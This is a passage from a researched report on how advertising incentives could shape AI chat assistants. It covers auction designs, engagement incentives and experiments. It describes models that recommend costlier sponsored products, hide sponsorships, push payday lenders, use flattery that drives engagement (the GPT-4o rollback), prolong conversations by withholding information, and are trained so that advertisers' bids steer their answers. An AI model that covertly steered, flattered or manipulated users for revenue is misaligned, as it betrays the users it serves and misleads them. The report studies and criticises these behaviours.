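- Topic: steer towards subjects that sell. This raises *p*.

The table shows the platform's average revenue per conversation, calculated from the model, once advertisers have adjusted their bids. It uses the earlier example of two advertisers for whom a click is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $1.

| | Second price, no reserve | First price, no reserve | Either format, reserve of 50 cents |
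|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation reveals nothing, *p* = 50% | 16.7 cents | 16.7 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Conversation eventually reveals everything, *p* = 50% | 16.7 cents | 8.3 cents | 22.9 cents |
| Conversation eventually reveals everything, *p* = 60% | 20.0 cents | 12.0 cents | 27.0 cents |

Selection is worth nothing in a second-price auction with two bidders and no reserve, because the platform sells the ad before the assistant asks anything. With the reserve, learning everything raises revenue by 10%. The gain can be much larger with more bidders. In the earlier example with ten equal bids, waiting for the right moment more than quadrupled second-price revenue.

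In a first-price auction, the platform's incentive to change how the assistant talks depends on whether advertisers have already bid. Suppose two advertisers have each bid $1, each ad suits half of users, a bad match takes an average of one message to become apparent, and the average user stays for ten messages. The platform would earn an average of 50 cents by selling at once and about 64 cents by waiting for the best moment. If sharper questions exposed bad matches twice as fast, it would earn about 68 cents. So once the bids are in, a first-price platform always has an incentive to make the assistant more inquisitive. Advertisers who expect this will bid less, which is why learning halves first-price revenue in the table.

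Advertisers can't see when the auction runs, but anyone can open an account and count the assistant's questions. A first-price platform without a reserve could therefore gain from an assistant known for asking very few questions, since advertisers would have less reason to expect a delay. The platform would still be tempted to make the assistant ask more, because standing bids take time to fall.

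A platform can also improve ad selection without changing the assistant's replies. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) reports that Microsoft tested a trained ad-selection agent in Copilot for 20 days and that it raised revenue per mille, a standard measure of ad income, by 22%. The share of opportunities filled with ads rose by 74%, so better matching may account for only part of the extra income. Still, a company that can earn more by interpreting conversations better has less need to make its assistant ask more questions.

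Volume matters little in a model with a single ad. Under second price, keeping users longer changes nothing. Under first price, only the ratio *r*/λ counts, so doubling the average stay to twenty messages has exactly the same effect as doubling the speed of learning. The picture changes when a conversation can carry several ads. If each reply has a probability *a* of carrying an ad, each ad earns *R* on average and a share *r* of users leaves after each reply, the average conversation earns

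*aR* ÷ *r*

The heavy ChatGPT users in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) averaged six exchanges per conversation. If 13% of replies carry an ad, as in Robinson's data, six replies carry 0.78 ads on average and seven carry 0.91. One more reply would therefore raise revenue by a sixth under either auction format, even if the assistant learned nothing from it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a method for grading assistants, lists tactics that would produce extra replies, including withholding information that the assistant could give at once and leaving a thread unresolved so that the user has a reason to return.

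Topic is the only one of the three incentives that raises revenue in every column of the table. Raising *p* from 50% to 60% adds 20% to second-price revenue without a reserve and 44% to first-price revenue. First-price revenue rises more because advertisers also shade their bids less when a rival is more likely to remain in the running. An assistant can raise *p* by making a product more appealing or by spending more of the conversation on subjects where there is something to buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which shoppers chose sponsored products more often when a chat assistant actively persuaded them, but not significantly more often than on a search page when the assistant only listed those products first.

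### When advertisers pay for the question

Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025), in *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, go further and let advertisers influence what the assistant asks. All three held positions at Google Research. Perplexity had already experimented with sponsored follow-up prompts in 2024.

In the model, a platform has one ad to place and can first show the user one of several prompts. The platform and the advertisers don't know what this user wants, but they know how common each kind of user is and how often each kind would buy from each advertiser. Only each advertiser knows what a sale is worth to it. The user clicks the prompt or ignores it, and the platform and the advertisers see the response and revise their estimates.

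In their example, a user asks about running shoes. The user is equally likely to be an experienced trail runner, a beginner on trails, an experienced road runner or a beginner on roads. A maker of professional trail shoes values a sale at $50 and would sell to 90% of the experienced trail runners and 30% of the beginners on trails. A maker of road shoes values a sale at $30 and would sell to 40% of the experienced road runners and 80% of the beginners on roads. Neither would make any sales to the other's runners.

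The platform can offer the prompt "I am looking for trail running shoes" or the narrower "I am an experienced trail runner". Bhawalkar and colleagues calculate the average value of the ad space after each prompt. The other figures are derived from the same numbers.

| Prompt | Value of the ad space to the winner | Second-price revenue, no reserve | Second-price revenue, reserve of $30 per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
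| None | $15.00 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| "I am an experienced trail runner" | $20.25 | $3.75 | $15.75 |
| "I am looking for trail running shoes" | $24.00 | $0 | $18.00 |

The prompt about trail shoes is the most useful, but without a reserve it earns the platform nothing, because it always eliminates one of the two bidders. A platform that cared only about revenue therefore wouldn't ask the user anything. With a reserve, the most useful prompt becomes the most profitable. The platform has to set the reserve carefully, because the road-shoe maker would pay at most $30.

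Bhawalkar and colleagues instead have their platform maximize the value of the ad space to advertisers, and leave revenue to future research. They compare two designs. In the end-to-end design, each advertiser submits one bid per sale. The platform picks the prompt that gives the ad space the highest expected value, observes the response, and gives the space to the advertiser with the highest quality-weighted bid. Each advertiser pays for the value the others lose because it takes part. This combines the usual second-price payment with a charge for any influence its bid had on the choice of prompt. Advertisers do best by bidding their true values, as in a simple second-price auction.

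The modular design, which holds one auction for the prompt and another for the ad, is easier to build but can lose most of the ad space's value. Suppose there are 100 kinds of user and 100 advertisers, and every sale is worth $1. One prompt reveals which kind of user this is. Each kind has an ideal advertiser and a rival that is almost as good, so competition takes nearly all of the winner's profit. Another prompt reveals nothing. The ad auction then goes to an advertiser that suits three kinds of user, and because its closest competitors suit only two, it keeps a comfortable margin. That advertiser would pay up to 1 cent for the useless prompt, while all 100 together would pay about a hundredth of a cent for the revealing one. The platform therefore shows the useless prompt, and the ad space is worth about 3 cents on average instead of $1. With more kinds of user, the loss grows without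 limit. Switching to a first-price prompt auction, or making every advertiser pay its bid, does not remove the problem.

Advertisers in this design pay for prompts that leave them without close rivals, and these may not be the prompts that best reveal what the user wants. The user's benefit counts in the model only to the extent that it leads to a sale. Prompts in the model also only reveal tastes, but a real prompt about trail running might give someone the idea of trying it. In a footnote, Bhawalkar and colleagues write that letting advertisers' interests steer a conversation would require "utmost care", and they make no claims about their employers' plans. They also note that the most popular search engines have policies against using commercial interest to choose suggested queries, although Google lets some publishers consider revenue when choosing related searches for their own pages.

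### How much influence do the assistant's messages have?

Karnam and colleagues collected 825,000 exchanges with ChatGPT from 300 people who had requested their data under European privacy law. ChatGPT proposed a direction for the conversation in 43% of exchanges, and users followed slightly over 40% of these proposals. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one proposal rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period, increasing markedly after GPT-4o was released. Users also disclosed personal data more often. The data end in January 2026, before ChatGPT had ads, so advertising can't explain the trend. Users were therefore already accustomed to taking the assistant's suggestions when ads arrived.

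Asking shoppers more questions doesn't necessarily increase sales. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes an A/B test on real customers of a shopping assistant. One version collected more context before recommending anything. Its conversations were longer, but the rise in purchases was not statistically significant. This would make sense if assistants can increase volume more easily than they can improve selection, though one test of one shopping tool is thin evidence.

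Many users also give the assistant little chance to ask questions. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people sought advice on a purchase. In 49 of them, the user sent no further message about it, so a platform that waited for a second message would usually not have received one. An assistant that ended its first reply with a good question might get more second messages, which would help with both selection and volume.

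Features other than wording also affect how long people stay. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that slower answers led to fewer follow-up questions on a French site where visitors compare chatbots. On message content, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This is a correlation, and people who want a long, intimate conversation may also be the ones who invite such messages.

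### How revenue could reach the model

A company could deliberately reward a model for ad income. Nothing suggests that OpenAI does this, and it has promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. But revenue can affect a model even if no one makes it a training goal.

A/B tests are one way that selling ads can change how an assistant talks. Suppose a company tries several versions of its assistant and releases the one that brings people back most often. When it sells only subscriptions, it does this to keep its customers. Once it sells ads, every return visit is also a chance to show more of them, so the same test favours versions that earn more ad revenue, even if nobody is thinking about advertising. Separating the ad system from the system that writes the replies doesn't prevent this, because the test measures how often people return to the product as a whole.

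*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an online post, describes how this could happen but says the effect has probably been small so far, because each test yields only one bit of information, whether to release the version. Small gains could still add up. If the rate at which users return varies across five candidate versions with a standard deviation of 1%, picking the best one raises the rate by about 1.2% on average. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and five such gains would total roughly 6%. This assumes that the tests measure returns accurately, the gains last and nothing else influences the choice.

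A model could also learn to name more products from user ratings, even if the company kept all ad data out of its training. People might give more thumbs-up ratings to replies that name a product they can buy straight away.

The best-documented case of such a signal causing problems is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which was unrelated to ads. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes, including the new signal based on ratings, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the company weighed these impressions against good A/B results and released the model. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

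*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to four of them, the version OpenAI released, called HH internally, stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it did too much to keep the conversation going. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's attention to return visits by saying that people come back to a useful product.

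The case supports the third premise in one respect, because a measure of what users do shaped the choice of model, and people who noticed the problem could not stop the release. But the comparison is limited, because the flattery was so obvious that users complained at once, while an assistant that asked one unnecessary question about holidays would probably attract no complaints.

### A question that serves both sides

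The user with a free week in May asks where to go, and the assistant replies, "Do you prefer beaches or museums?" The answer improves the advice, and it also helps the platform choose between showing an ad for the resort and one for the city hotel. A conscientious travel agent and an advertising department could both have written this question, so readers can't tell from its wording whether an incentive has distorted the assistant's behavior.

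A better test is whether the assistant would have asked the question if no ad could be sold. The question about beaches and museums passes easily, and so does one about the budget. "Are you planning to book today?" probably fails, because advertisers would pay to know the answer but it barely affects where the user should go. A question about the user's favourite hotel chain might fail at the start of the conversation but pass later, when the user is choosing a hotel.

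The test does not depend on motive. If the assistant would have asked the question anyway, the answer's monetary value does not harm the user, apart from any privacy they give up. The comparison should be with an assistant that has the same budget from another source, because ads help pay for free assistants, and a company without that income might cut useful questions to save on computing.

A single conversation can't show what the assistant would have done without the advertising incentive. Comparing how often it asks questions of users who see ads and of subscribers on ad-free plans would miss any influence that came in through training if both groups get the same model, because both would be affected. Comparing successive versions of the model would be more informative, although versions differ for many other reasons. The test also has to cover what the assistant leaves out, since an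 assistant that suggests three islands and no cities may have steered the user without asking anything improper.

### Would anything outweigh the gain?

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, argued in February 2026 that the safest course was to have no ads. Its post, *Claude is a space to think*, gives the example of a user with trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress, habits and surroundings, while one with ads would also have to consider whether the conversation offers a chance to sell something. This report calls this the topic incentive. Anthropic adds that even ads kept separate from the replies create a reason to maximize how long people stay and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also argues that developers don't yet understand well how the goals they set shape a model's behaviour, so an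 advertising goal could have unpredictable results.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it earns its money from businesses and subscribers and competes with OpenAI. It concedes that its choice has costs, that ads users choose to see might avoid some of the problems, and that it may revisit the decision. Subscriptions don't remove every incentive. A subscriber who pays a flat fee for a plan without ads brings in no extra revenue by sending more messages, which weakens the incentive to prolong a conversation. But the company still wants subscribers to renew, and OpenAI chose HH partly based on return visits when ChatGPT had no ads.

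OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned the day the company began testing ads, SiliconANGLE reports in *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In an essay for The New York Times, reprinted in DT Next as *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, she accepts that ads can pay for wide access to AI and expects OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles. She worries about later ones because she thinks the company is building a business that gives it strong reasons to override its own rules. She points to Facebook, whose promises about privacy and user votes eroded under pressure from advertising. She would prefer to have businesses subsidize free users, give an independent board binding authority over the use of conversations for ads, or put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative.

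Hitzig's argument is a forecast, and one company's history is limited evidence for it. Whether it comes true depends largely on the fourth premise, where trust, competition and subscriptions all counteract the incentive to some degree.

Distrust reduces what a platform can learn about its users. In a survey cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), some users of AI assistants said they would be less willing to use personalization if ads arrived, so a platform that pushed too hard for information could end up with less of it. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026), an economic model of emotional support chatbots, reaches a similar result. A chatbot that profits from engagement sometimes tells users who are fine that they need support, but it has to be more honest with sceptical users because they are harder to persuade. Both effects depend on users being suspicious. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that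 its ads had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. This is reassuring about the ads it was showing then, but it also means that a fall in trust was not yet giving the company a reason to hold back.

Competition lets dissatisfied users switch to other assistants, including ones without ads, but it can also strengthen the volume incentive. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A company can pursue such a goal by making its assistant more useful or by making it harder to stop using.

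Subscriptions are the easiest of the three to quantify. OpenAI told investors that it expected more than $17 billion in consumer revenue from ChatGPT in 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), and its goal for ad revenue that year was $2.5 billion, according to Axios. Even if it met that goal, a change to the assistant that raised ad revenue by 10% would bring in $250 million, and losing less than 2% of its other consumer revenue would cancel the gain. In the model in *Monetizing Intelligence*, better service can also make the advertising itself more valuable, which is another reason to give good answers.

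That balance would shift if advertising grew as planned. OpenAI aims for $100 billion in ad revenue in 2030. A 10% gain would then be worth $10 billion a year, more than half the consumer revenue it expected from ChatGPT in 2026.

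## What if the auction decides the wording of the answer?

When a platform sells a separate ad unit, the auction itself does not change the assistant's reply. Researchers have designed other auctions in which advertisers bid to influence what the assistant writes. The city hotel would then pay for a sentence in the answer that recommends it, instead of a labelled box underneath.

There is no public evidence that any deployed assistant uses such an auction. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the industry's current ads as external to the reply. *Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Baidu's AI answers among the services that use sponsored cards. Both papers mention this only in passing, so they can't rule out unannounced experiments. Some of the research comes from companies that could use such an auction. Everyone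 who wrote *LLM-Auction* works for Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group.

### Early designs

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, by Duetting, Mirrokni and colleagues, proposed in 2024 to auction each word of a reply in turn. Every advertiser has its own language model, and its bid affects how much that model influences the text. Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues auctioned segments of a reply. Their system retrieves ads as if they were reference documents, picks the one with the highest product of bid and similarity to the query, and has the model work it into the text. Dubey, Feng and colleagues auctioned prominence within a summary. Their method requires a model that can follow numerical instructions about how much attention to give each ad, which is difficult in practice, according to *LERA*. In MOSAIC, by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, the model writes several complete replies, and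 a lottery weighted by their value to advertisers picks one.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between these approaches. Auctions over words or whole replies can use the full context but often have to run the model many times. Looking up ads takes less computation but may match them crudely.

### Picking the ad before the model writes

*LERA* keeps the lookup and adds a better measure of relevance. A language model first reduces the query to two or three keywords. The system compares these with each advertiser's description, multiplies the similarity by the bid, and shortlists the top five. It then asks the model which of the five ads would fit best, or whether to show none, and uses the model's probability for each option as a score. The option with the highest product of score and bid wins. If an ad wins, the model receives its description and writes the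 reply around it.

The winner pays the lowest bid that would have made the shortlist and won the final ranking. Suppose the city hotel bids $3 and gets a score of 0.6, while the resort bids $4 and gets 0.2. The hotel wins by 1.8 to 0.8, and a bid of $1.33 would have matched the resort. If the hotel needed $1.50 to make the shortlist, it pays $1.50 per click. As in an ordinary second-price auction, advertisers do best by bidding their true value. The proof assumes that bids don't affect the relevance scores, that the chance of a click is unrelated to its value, and that advertisers estimate this value correctly on average.

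The option of showing no ad always counts as a bid of 1, so it becomes less likely to win as bids rise. If the model gives showing no ad a score of 0.7 and the hotel's ad a score of 0.2, the ad still appears once the hotel bids more than $3.50.

On 240 test queries, each with one correct choice among 100 invented advertisers, the system chose correctly 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the model. Choosing by similarity alone was correct at most 63% of the time. But every advertiser bid the same amount, so the test measures how well the system matches ads to queries, not how much bids can change the choice.

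In the version for ongoing dialogue, the model's instructions are to work in the winner "without mentioning other brands". The assistant therefore couldn't compare the city hotel with a rival in those sentences, even if the comparison would be useful.

### Bidding on every word

Liu and colleagues return to the idea of influencing each token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes in one step. For each advertiser, their system estimates how valuable the rest of the reply would be after each possible next token, and shifts the ordinary model's probabilities towards the more valuable tokens. This gives each advertiser its own version of the model. The system picks an advertiser at random, in proportion to a set of weights, and draws the next token from that advertiser's version. Advertisers whose versions gave this token a high probability then gain weight. If the reply starts to describe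 cobbled streets, the city hotel's weight rises, and the following words become more likely to suit the hotel.

When the reply is complete, the system draws a winner according to the final weights and turns the winner's name in the text into a link. Only the winner pays. The price is its reported value for the finished reply, minus a discount based on how much its participation added to the total value the auction could expect at the start. Liu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an advertiser's best strategy at every point, whatever the model has already written. In practice, advertisers couldn't calculate a value for every possible next word, so the platform would estimate these values for them. The guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of the platform's estimates, which advertisers would have to trust.

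In simulations with three advertisers for each of three topics (workouts, holidays and cars), the system earned 0.83 per reply in the study's units. Writing a reply to suit each advertiser and then holding a second-price auction earned 0.75, and MOSAIC earned 0.53.

Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, also start from an ordinary model and let bids shift what it writes. They run a separate auction for each segment (a token, a sentence or a paragraph), and a segment doesn't have to contain an ad.

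### Training the model to follow the bids

Zhao and colleagues build the auction into the model's training. The model receives the user's query and profile, a list of 100 ads and each advertiser's bid, and writes a reply that can include any of the ads. Training rewards each reply as follows:

reward = sum of (bid × predicted click probability) − 10 × (number of ads)² − 500 if the formatting is wrong

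Training alternates between two steps. One step trains a click predictor on simulated users' responses to the model's replies. In the other, the model writes five replies to each query, and training makes the one with the highest reward more likely and clearly worse ones less likely. A further term, with strength β, penalizes departures from the model's original replies. The trained model reads the bids and writes the reply in a single pass, so there is no separate auction.

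In one example, a user asks for herbal teas suitable for middle-aged and elderly people. When the bid for a product called Progesterone Tea is 1 and the bid for an American ginseng tea is 41, the trained model recommends the ginseng. When the Progesterone Tea bid rises to 100, the model answers the same question by recommending that tea instead, as a blend for middle-aged and older women that supports "endocrine regulation", and no longer mentions the ginseng.

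The reward formula can account for the switch. Suppose users click either ad half the time. When Progesterone Tea bids 1 and ginseng bids 41, ginseng alone scores 0.5 × 41 − 10 = 10.5, while Progesterone Tea alone scores −9.5. If Progesterone Tea bids 100 instead, it scores 40 alone. Adding ginseng would then bring in another 20.5 but raise the penalty by 30, because the penalty grows with the square of the number of ads.

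The best possible model under this objective wouldn't switch all at once. It would write each reply with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/β)

The table applies this rule with β set at 10 and assumes the original model was equally likely to write each of the four replies.

| Progesterone Tea's bid | No ad | Progesterone Tea only | Ginseng only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
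| 1 | 23% | 9% | 65% | 3% |
| 30 | 16% | 27% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 | 7% | 52% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 69% | 4% | 27% |

LLM-Auction charges advertisers what they bid, so those that maximize profit still bid less than a click is worth to them, though the gap is smaller when a higher bid would change the reply more. Zhao and colleagues prove that truthful bidding is best only for advertisers that want as much value as possible while earning a fixed return on their spending. For example, an advertiser of this kind that values a click at $3 and wants $2 of value for every dollar it spends should bid $1.50. A lower bid would win fewer clicks, and a higher one would miss the target return. The proof applies to the best possible model, which a trained model only approximates.

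In the tests, bids ranged from 1 to 100 and a small language model simulated the users. The untrained model earned 70 per query. The other results are below. Clicks per reply are calculated from the number of ads and the click rate.

| Method | Revenue per query | Ads per reply | Clicks per reply | Average price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup auction, after Hajiaghayi and colleagues | 82 | 2.98 | 1.31 | 63 |
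| MOSAIC | 107 | 3.33 | 1.85 | 58 |
| LLM-Auction | 171 | 2.44 | 1.86 | 92 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to ads that fit the query better, and the trained model does need fewer ads to get the same number of clicks. But it gets no more clicks than MOSAIC, so its 60% higher revenue comes from sending those clicks to higher bidders. All the methods used first-price payments and the same fixed bids, so the comparison doesn't account for how real advertisers would adjust their bids.

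### Selling influence inside the model

In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose selling advertisers influence over a model's neurons, the small units whose signals combine to produce its output. To find the neurons linked to a brand such as Hyatt, they give the model unfinished sentences that the name would complete, such as one about the safest hotel for a business trip. They measure how much each neuron contributes to the name and subtract its contribution to competing brands. While the model writes a reply, the system doubles the signals of the neurons an advertiser has bought.

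Each advertiser gets a menu of neuron counts and prices before the model starts writing. A separate neural network sets the prices using the other advertisers' bids, and the system picks the option that gives the advertiser the greatest gain according to its own bid. Since an advertiser's bid can't change its own prices, Yun and colleagues conclude that it should bid truthfully. This assumes that an advertiser's clicks depend only on the neurons it buys. If rivals' neurons also matter, an advertiser might gain by overbidding to raise the rivals' prices.

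In one example, a user who has seen news of a humanitarian crisis asks for a credible place to donate, and the Red Cross and UNICEF bid. At a price of zero, the reply mentions the Red Cross briefly. For 0.372, the system amplifies 200 of its neurons, and the reply gives more detail and a link to the Red Cross website. For 0.419, it amplifies 700, and the Red Cross appears much earlier in the reply.

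Yun and colleagues tested 100 pairs of brands on three small models. Amplifying more of a brand's neurons made the model mention it more often, and the rival's neurons had only a secondary effect. Tripling the neurons' signals instead of doubling them often made the model repeat brand names over and over. The menus earned more than an auction in which each advertiser pays for the value that others lose because it takes part, though Yun and colleagues show this only in a chart.

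### What changes for the model

When ads appear in a separate unit, commercial pressure reaches the answer only indirectly, for example through A/B tests or user ratings. When the auction covers the answer itself, the influence is deliberate, though the method varies. LERA leaves the model unchanged and adds an instruction for some replies. Yun and colleagues change the model's internal signals while it writes, and the platform can turn this off for the next user.

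LLM-Auction trains advertisers' influence into the model. The earlier argument about incentives assumed that training responds to revenue, and here the main part of the reward is bids multiplied by expected clicks. The model also learns what sort of reply gets clicks. When Zhao and colleagues hid the text of the reply from the click predictor, revenue fell by 55%. This method trains the model to steer users, which would directly contradict a pledge such as OpenAI's answer independence.

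### Would the tests notice a biased recommendation?

All four designs include a measure of what is good for the user. Suppose the assistant recommends the resort to a museum-goer because the resort bid more, and everything the assistant says about the resort is true.

| Design | What counts as good for the user | Would the biased recommendation lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| *LERA* | Ads cover the types of product the user asked for | No |
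| Liu and colleagues | The reply is relevant, informative and fluent, and the ad is natural, accurate and unobtrusive | Only if the reply seemed less relevant or the ad intrusive |
| Zhao and colleagues | Few ads and correct formatting | No |
| Yun and colleagues | Another model finds the reply relevant and coherent | Only if the other model noticed the poor fit |

Some of these measures favour advertising. In one of LERA's examples, a user wants a crunchy snack, a herbal tea and a desk fan. One reply suggests all three, but its coverage score is only 33% because all its ads are for home products. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the ordinary model's replies without ads score about 53 for quality, while their own system scores 66.5. The gap is probably due to the marks for how natural and accurate the ad is, which a reply without an ad can't easily earn. Yun and colleagues' judge gives top marks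 for relevance to replies that also uncover the user's "potential demands".

The penalty for moving away from the original model, which Liu and colleagues also use, offers some protection, but a high enough bid can outweigh it. The penalty measures how unusual the new replies are, not how much worse they are for the user. If the original model recommended the resort to 10% of museum-goers, a model that always recommended it would incur a penalty of at least β × ln 10, or 23 points with β at 10. An advertiser that bids 100 and gets a click half the time adds 50 points.

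Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is too coarse for real use. They warn that ads could make misleading claims or make it hard to tell a helpful recommendation from sponsored persuasion, and they suggest adding measures of accuracy, bias and trust. Their simulated users made the same decision as the majority of three human annotators on 75% of 703 ads. This shows only that the simulated users click somewhat as people do, and people may click on a recommendation that serves them badly.

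A better grading model might help, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Ai and colleagues collected 18,576 human judgments on where to put an ad in an answer, and asked eight leading models to predict them. Each judgment favored one of two versions or called a tie, and the best model was right about half the time. Swapping the order of the versions changed an average of 31% of the models' verdicts. Newer models may do better than those in the study, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The answer was the same in both versions, so the study didn't test whether models can detect a biased recommendation. That is probably harder, because it requires knowing what the assistant should have recommended.

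A more direct test would give the model the same question with every bid set to zero, then ask people which of the two replies suits the user better. In the herbal tea example, they would judge whether a hormone-themed blend was better advice than what the model suggested without bids.

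## What do experiments show about models with commercial motives?

Experiments show that a model can favour a sponsor just because its instructions suggest doing so, even without advertisers bidding on its wording. In simulations, training a model to make sales or win approval also changes its behaviour, though sometimes only slightly. Hardly anyone has tested whether carrying ads changes how today's ad-supported assistants talk.

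### Models told to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the job of a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt asked the model to give priority to certain airlines, whose tickets earned the company a commission, but left the decision to the model. A user then asked for a flight, and the options were a cheap one and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They picked the sponsors at random each time so that a model's brand preferences wouldn't distort the results.

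Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference, but the user's apparent wealth did. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Letting the models reason first widened this gap.

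In a follow-up, the prompt also stated the size of the commission and how much money the user had. Most models responded to the user's money, but less consistently to the commission. By contrast, the trained model in *LLM-Auction* made recommendations that followed the bids. However, many of the models Wu and colleagues tested already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate.

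When users asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the settings. The researchers found no false statements about either flight. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it didn't disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

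How a model handles one conflict of interest is a poor guide to how it will handle another. In one test, a student asked for help with a maths problem, and the prompt encouraged the model to promote study services if the user needed them. All the models solved the problem, so the student didn't need a study service. Claude Opus 4.5 still recommended a service in 25% of its replies, while GPT-5.1 never did. In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders if the user needed them. GPT-5.1 recommended the lender in 71% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in at most 1%.

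When told to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. Users may have more success with their own instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models and added short requests that a user could type. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero across two from OpenAI, though it helps only people who think to type it.

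These experiments are relevant to the premise that companies adjust a model's instructions in response to revenue. They show that a company could change what many models recommend by adding one suggestion to the system prompt, with no retraining. They don't show that any company has done so. The main models tested are also about a year old, and their successors may behave differently.

### What persuasion does to people's choices

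An assistant that favours a sponsor earns more only if people follow its advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested whether they do, using 2,012 American eBook readers in January and February 2026. Each participant chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books on offer were sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, while others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

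| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

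To compute the detection score, take the books each participant named as promoted, find the share that were sponsored, and average that share across participants. Participants who noticed no bias score zero.

The effect came from the instruction to persuade, not the chat format, and the five models were about equally persuasive. The share was about 6 points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, so labels may still have a modest effect.

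The models rarely made things up. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, which they often described flatly or with caveats. Conversations with more of both were more likely to end with a sponsored book being chosen. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it resembles the flight experiments, where models left out information without stating anything false.

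It is less clear whether the persuasion made people worse off. After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, and the researchers conclude that the models had created real interest. But most people in every group took the dollar, so the swap is a crude measure of how well the book suited them. When participants then learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and 3 points in the neutral chat, but barely changed on the search page. People also rated every version of the assistant, including those that steered them, above the search page, so satisfaction ratings would be a poor way to detect steering.

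The study covered a single session with a cheap product. Real advertisers would target suitable customers, which could make persuasion more effective, but people who used the same assistant for months might grow suspicious.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier experiment with 179 people, compared answers without ads to answers with labelled or unlabelled ads in the text. Participants struggled to spot the ads but disliked them once they knew the ads were there. Adding ads lowered the model's scores on some standard tests by only about 2%, so a general drop in quality would not have revealed them.

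*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. The researchers matched volunteers' web browsing with their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. After an assistant recommended a brand, people were more likely to visit that brand's website and, to a much lesser extent, the websites of similar brands it hadn't named. Much of the raw effect disappeared once the researchers separated out passing mentions, such as "your Netflix download", which often involved brands people already used. The recommendations were not ads and were not randomly assigned, and the data cover visits, not purchases. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a marketing technology company with an interest in showing that such mentions matter.

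Together, these studies support the premise behind the topic incentive, that the assistant's messages affect what people choose. They also suggest that a loss of trust may do little to restrain a platform, since fewer than one in four people in the eBook experiment noticed any bias when the assistant tried to persuade them without a warning.

### Training for sales or approval

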